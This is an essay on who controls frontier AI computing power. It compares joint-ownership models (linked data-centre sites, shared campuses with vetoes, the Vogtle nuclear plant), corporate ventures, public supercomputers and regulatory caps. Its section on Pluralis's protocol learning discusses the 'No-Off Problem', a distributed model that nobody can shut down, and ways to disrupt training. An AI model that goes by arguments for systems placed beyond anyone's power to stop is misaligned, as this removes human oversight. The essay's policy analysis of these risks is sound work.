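If AI takes over most research, computing power will matter more, because the researchers will run on chips. A company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents could run about 50 times as many AI researchers as the owner of a 20 MW site, with the same number of chips per researcher for experiments. Rivals with open models would also speed up, so the doubling example exaggerates the divergence, though they would have weaker AI researchers and far fewer chips.

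At the speeds measured so far, a lag of four to seven months seems too short for a leader to keep a particular ability to itself for long. That would change if the leader could use those months to make several years' worth of progress, or to cut rivals off from chips and customers. Published evidence does not show research moving that fast, but the most relevant data are inside the laboratories.

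### Relevance and premise 5

Premise 5 is largely right about who reaches the frontier first. Small owners cannot pay for the experiments that leading developers run, and no leading developer needs any one of them. But "well below the frontier" poorly describes an owner with 20–100 MW, whose chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within months. Such an owner lacks methods, data and research capacity more than chips for the final run.

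Developers with much less computing power than the American leaders have reproduced most frontier abilities within months, and better algorithms should bring today's abilities within reach of networks that pool dispersed computing power in roughly three to five years. Dispersed computing power can therefore limit how long any developer has an ability to itself, as long as the owners of that computing power can learn the leaders' methods and AI-driven research does not make a lead of a few months decisive.

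## Arrangements that could keep ownership dispersed at frontier scale

Suppose companies want to build 10 GW of AI computing, about eight times the IT power of the largest site in November 2026. One company could own all of it on a single campus. Ten companies could instead each own a 1 GW site and connect the sites with dedicated fibre, or each own a tenth of a single campus. The table uses Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt.

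| | One owner, one campus | Ten owners, ten linked sites | Ten owners, one campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost | $380 billion | $380 billion, plus about 1% for fibre links | $38 billion per owner |
| Training speed | Full | Up to about 5% slower, if large batches work | Full |
| Who can start a full-size run | The owner | All ten together | Depends on the contract |
| Who can stop it | The owner | Nobody alone | The operator, or owners with a veto |

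Borrowing could cost smaller owners more than fibre does. If they paid 8% for capital while a giant company paid 6%, their annual cost per gigawatt would be about 6% higher, whether they built separately or together.

The linked sites could open sooner than a single large campus, since ten builders can work at once and each site needs a smaller grid connection. Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach almost 1 GW. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, with at least 10 GW of new power infrastructure, should open its first 800 MW in 2028 and be finished in 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

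An owner with its own 1 GW site needs nobody's permission to train on it. With today's chips it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. A run across all ten sites needs ten owners to agree, but after it starts, an owner can withdraw only its own tenth. If k owners leave at the beginning, a 100-day run takes:

days = 100 ÷ (1 − k/10)

If ten owners each contribute 1 GW to a 100-day training run, and training speed is proportional to power, the run takes 111 days if one owner leaves at the start and 200 days if five do. No owner commands all 10 GW, but none can stop the others from finishing the run by leaving.

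Owners of a shared campus can write a veto into the contract. If a decision needs the support of at least a fraction q of the ownership, an owner with a share s can block it alone when s is greater than 1 − q. With ten equal owners and a 90% threshold, it takes two owners to block a run, because if only one objects, the other nine still hold the required 90%. The veto works only if the operator obeys the vote, since the operator's staff control the machines.

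The Ohio project splits the roles differently, with several companies sharing the risk but OpenAI deciding what to train. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate the campus, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and has reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026) cites an estimate that the campus could cost at least $500 billion, and reports that OpenAI would control the equipment.

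### Joint ownership of a power plant

Electricity companies have long shared plants that would be too large for most of them to build alone. The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia has four reactors with a combined capacity of about 4,700 MW. Oglethorpe Power's *2025 Form 10 K* (2026), the annual report of one co-owner, lists these shares:

| Owner | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | Investor-owned utility | 45.7% |
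| Oglethorpe Power | Cooperative of 38 local electricity cooperatives | 30.0% |
| MEAG Power | Joint agency of 48 cities and one county | 22.7% |
| Dalton | City utility | 1.6% |

Each owner pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the electricity. Georgia Power acts as agent for all four owners and decides when the plant generates. Its sister company, Southern Nuclear, runs the reactors. Any owner can veto large optional investments. An owner that misses a payment loses its right to electricity from the plant.

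Joint ownership let a cooperative, Oglethorpe, take part in a project of frontier size. Oglethorpe borrowed $8.6 billion for the two newest reactors, enough to pay for almost a quarter of a 1 GW AI site. The US Department of Energy guaranteed more than $4.6 billion of its construction costs, so Oglethorpe did not rely on its own credit alone.

The arrangement nearly collapsed in 2018, when the budget for the two Vogtle reactors rose by $2.3 billion in a year. The owners had to vote on whether to continue, and Power Magazine reported that continuing required approval from owners holding 90% of the project. Oglethorpe could therefore have stopped construction alone. It refused to stay unless the partners capped its costs (Swartz, 2018, *Vogtle lives on, with more risks for Georgia Power*).

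Under the deal that followed, Georgia Power would pay 55.7% of any overrun between $800 million and $1.6 billion, and 65.7% of the next $500 million. For an overrun of $2.1 billion, this would move $180 million of costs from the other owners to Georgia Power. But the owners gave up their votes on future cost increases, and Georgia Power gained the right to cancel the project at its sole discretion, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle owners vote to continue construction*.

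The deal also made it possible for ownership to reconcentrate. ENR's *Georgia Power Takes on More Risk For Future Vogtle Cost Increases* explains that if the overrun passed $2.1 billion, each smaller owner could give part of its share to Georgia Power, which would then pay the rest of that owner's construction costs. Borneo Bulletin reported that Oglethorpe later moved to freeze its costs, which would have raised Georgia Power's share to 47.7%. The owners disagreed about when Georgia Power's extra payments should begin, and two of them sued. Nuclear News' *Georgia Power to pay Vogtle co-owner for project cost overruns* (2023) reports that Georgia Power settled with Oglethorpe for $413 million. Oglethorpe's 2025 report still lists the original shares, so ownership stayed dispersed, though the smaller owners had lost much of their say over construction.

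Oglethorpe has little reason to sell its share because its members need the electricity and generally have the exclusive right to serve customers in their own areas. The Department of Energy, one of its lenders, may have to approve a major sale of the assets that secure the department's loans, some changes to the ownership agreements, and the replacement of Georgia Power as agent.

The same four owners share two units of a coal plant, Scherer, on different terms. Oglethorpe holds 60%, while Georgia Power, which operates the units, holds only 8.4%. Each owner can decide how much electricity to take from its share. Owners with at least 75% must consent to retiring a unit, so in practice both Oglethorpe and MEAG have to agree. One company's staff can therefore run a plant for several owners without deciding how each of them uses it.

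### What carries over to an AI site

Owners could divide an AI site's chips the way Scherer's owners divide its electricity. Each would benefit from the lower building and staffing costs of a large site and schedule its own share of the chips. But frontier training may need all the chips for one job, and the owners would then have to agree on a model, a budget and a date. Vogtle's owners don't need such an agreement because each can sell its share of the electricity independently.

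Georgia's utilities also compete with each other less than the owners of an AI model would. They compete for some large new customers, but exclusive territories protect most of their business. If ten AI companies each received a copy of the same model, they would have nearly identical products to sell, and price competition could leave them no money for the next training run. They could avoid this by selling through one joint company, but whoever ran that company would control access to the model.

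Chips also wear out or become obsolete far sooner than reactors. At Epoch AI's prices, replacing the servers and network equipment in a 10 GW campus would cost about $240 billion, perhaps every five years. If ten owners split this equally, each would owe $24 billion. An owner that could not pay might keep its tenth of the buildings but have no new chips in them, so the others would gain control without buying it out. For the arrangement to last, the owners would need to agree in advance on how to pay for replacements, much as Vogtle's owners had to settle who paid for overruns.

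Existing joint ventures in AI data centres avoid these problems by leaving all the computing to one company. Meta (2025) describes the venture behind its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected to spend $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, excluding chips. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will lease the entire campus. Its first lease lasts four years, with options to extend, and if Meta leaves, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value. The Blue Owl funds own most of the campus but get none of its computing power for their own use.

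GIC, a Singaporean state investor, and funds of the Australian asset manager Macquarie will jointly own Anthropic's Theseus venture, which will build and operate data centres for Anthropic alone, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Dina reports that the partners gave no figures for spending or capacity, so the venture's scale is unknown. The developer does not operate these sites, but the owners have agreed in advance to a single tenant.

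### Ownership through a network protocol

Pluralis, the startup behind several pooled training runs, wants to divide ownership of the model as well as of the machines. Its *Decentralized Training Looms* says the company aims to create a publicly owned competitor to the large developers. The paper argues that the quality of the best model matters more than cost, and that a network could win by attracting more computing power than any company has.

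*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes how dispersed ownership would work. Participants receive credentials in proportion to the computing they contribute. People need credentials to use the model, so participants can sell access and recover their costs. No participant may hold the whole model, because anyone who did could run it more cheaply in a data centre and make the credentials worthless.

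Splitting the layers among participants is not enough, since someone could leave and rejoin repeatedly under new names until they had copied every part. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the parts regularly so that copies from different times do not fit together. If V and U are neighbouring matrices in two parts of the model, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and changes them to:

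V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

The product stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel out. For example, if one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 0.5, their product is 3. With T = 2, they become 12 and 0.25, and the product is still 3. A thief who copied the first part before the change and the second part two changes later would have to guess a large random matrix to make them match.

For a model whose every part depends on its neighbours on both sides, as in a standard language model, the paper gives the approximate chance that an attacker collects a complete matching set:

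chance ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)^S

In this formula, T is the number of changes, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each part, and S is the number of parts. In a network of 400 machines with 32 parts and ten copies of each, an attacker with three machines has about a 2 in 10¹⁵ chance of success over a year if changes occur every 30 seconds. With 13 machines, 3pR is almost 1 and the formula no longer guarantees any protection. The protection therefore depends on ownership already being dispersed and on nobody secretly running many machines under different names.

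In the experiments, 10,000 changes left the quality of two small models almost unchanged, and changing the parts added 1.6% to training time. The larger model had about a billion parameters, so the method's performance at frontier scale is unknown. An attacker could also stitch mismatched parts together and retrain them, but this took at least 60% of the data needed to train from scratch. That would make theft expensive but would not meet Long's original requirement that extracting a model cost more than training a new one.

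The proposal lets members sell their credentials, so a rich buyer could collect them, and the owner of a large cluster could earn most of them by joining. Pluralis itself supplied most of the computing power in a snapshot of its 8-billion-parameter run, so proportional ownership would have given it most of the model. Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* describes a similar concentration of power among small groups on blockchain platforms, which were also meant to avoid central control.

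Long's case for reaching frontier scale rests partly on Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 GW in 2022. In 2024, he compared this with the 0.24 GW that Meta's planned 350,000 H100s would draw. That comparison is out of date because the 99 AI sites Epoch AI tracks now have 15.7 GW of IT power.

Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the main risk of such a network. A company can shut down its data centre, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines remain online to hold all its parts. Participants who earn money from the model would be reluctant to disconnect, and newcomers could replace those who did. Stopping a dangerous model would require nearly everyone to disconnect at about the same time.

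As an emergency measure during training, Long suggests joining the network and deliberately submitting bad updates. This would fail if the network could easily detect every bad update, and Long writes that the only remaining option may then be physical, such as cutting communication lines. Better protection against cheats would therefore make the model harder to stop. Long still argues that decentralised training reduces risk overall, because outsiders could inspect the training method and many participants would have to approve changes. His company would benefit if people accepted that argument, and open methods do not help much if nobody can act on what they find.

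Pluralis could still stop its own runs because it operates the central parts of the network. The No-Off Problem would arise if the company succeeded in making itself unnecessary.

### Public supercomputers

Governments can keep computing power that a private owner would lease to the highest bidder. JUPITER, the German machine on which the Domyn consortium is testing its model, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and about a sixtieth of Colossus 2's computing power. A research centre in Jülich operates it, and public funders award time on it to projects that apply through competitive calls.

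At the speed Domyn's engineers reached, the whole machine would take about six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, if it lost no time to failures or synchronisation. Kaplan gives that figure as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the machine could manage a run of that size, but only by shutting out hundreds of other projects. Public ownership removes the temptation to lease the machine, but the way time is allocated keeps any one group from using it at full scale. A government could reserve a machine for one run, but it would have to choose who trained the model and who could use it afterwards.

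### Limits on resale, ownership and access

Governments could also restrict what private owners do with their chips. A ban on sales, like the resale limits in some schemes that Trammell and Ho survey, would keep legal ownership dispersed, but it would do little to keep control dispersed unless it also covered leases. Leases can separate control from ownership. In 1985, Oglethorpe sold its 60% share of one Scherer unit to investors and leased it back, keeping all its rights under the ownership and operating agreements.

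Resale limits could also make it harder for small owners to borrow. A lender that cannot freely sell a bankrupt owner's chips has weaker collateral and would probably charge more interest. This would hurt the owners who most need loans, whom the limits are meant to protect, unless a government guaranteed the debt, as the US government did for the Vogtle nuclear plant.

A cap on ownership would directly limit the largest owners. If no company could own more than 10% of the world's AI computing power, Google, which has about a quarter of it, would have to dispose of roughly three-fifths of its chips. The cap would not limit companies that rent, such as OpenAI, which used about 11% of the world total at the end of 2025 but owned hardly any of it. A cap on use would cover renters, but regulators would have to count the capacity each company used across many owners and countries, and subsidiaries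 or resellers could hide the real user.

Equal-access duties would require owners to rent to all customers on the same terms. Georgia's transmission grid is a limited example. Its four owners, including Georgia Power and Dalton, have agreed to let each other use all the lines to reach their customers, so none has to build duplicates. A similar duty on AI sites could stop an owner from refusing a rival. But when chips are scarce, equal prices still favour whoever can pay the most, and in 2026 that often means the leading developers. To help smaller users, a regulator would also have to reserve some capacity for them or cap the price, and either measure would make building more capacity less attractive. Sites built for one tenant, like those of Theseus, might not be built under such a rule.

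Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has proposed "forced diffusion" of control over technology. According to ForkLog, his tools include common technical standards, an end to non-compete agreements, and licences that require people to share their improvements. These tools would not redistribute chips, but they might help owners of 20–100 MW sites, who lack the leaders' methods more than they lack chips for a final training run.

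The main objection to caps and access duties is that they would slow construction or move it abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delays are expensive and that a site's location has little effect on its returns. Even a modest approval process could therefore discourage building, and a developer could escape a national rule cheaply if another country had the electricity and could import the chips. A rule that covered access to customers as well as the location of chips would be harder to avoid, but the countries with the largest markets would have to cooperate.

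### Which arrangements spread control

Linked sites with separate owners come closest to combining low costs with independent control. Each site is large enough to be efficient, the fibre linking them adds little to the cost, and every owner can train alone if the others disagree. No independent companies have tried this at frontier scale. A shared campus could achieve similar costs if each owner scheduled its own chips, as at Scherer, and had a real veto over joint runs, but the operator would still have physical control.

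Both arrangements would fail if all the members leased to the same developer. The members' agreement would need to restrict leasing, which could cost an owner with no use for its own gigawatt billions of dollars in rent. Members with their own customers or public duties, like Vogtle's cooperatives and towns, are more likely to accept that cost than investors looking for rent. Each member would also have to be large, or have government backing, to afford a tenth of the project.

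Hyperion, Theseus and the Ohio lease spread legal ownership but not control. Vogtle spreads both legal ownership and output, but its smaller owners gave up their power to stop construction when they could not bear the costs. Pluralis's protocol would spread control furthest if it worked at scale, but nobody would be able to switch the model off.
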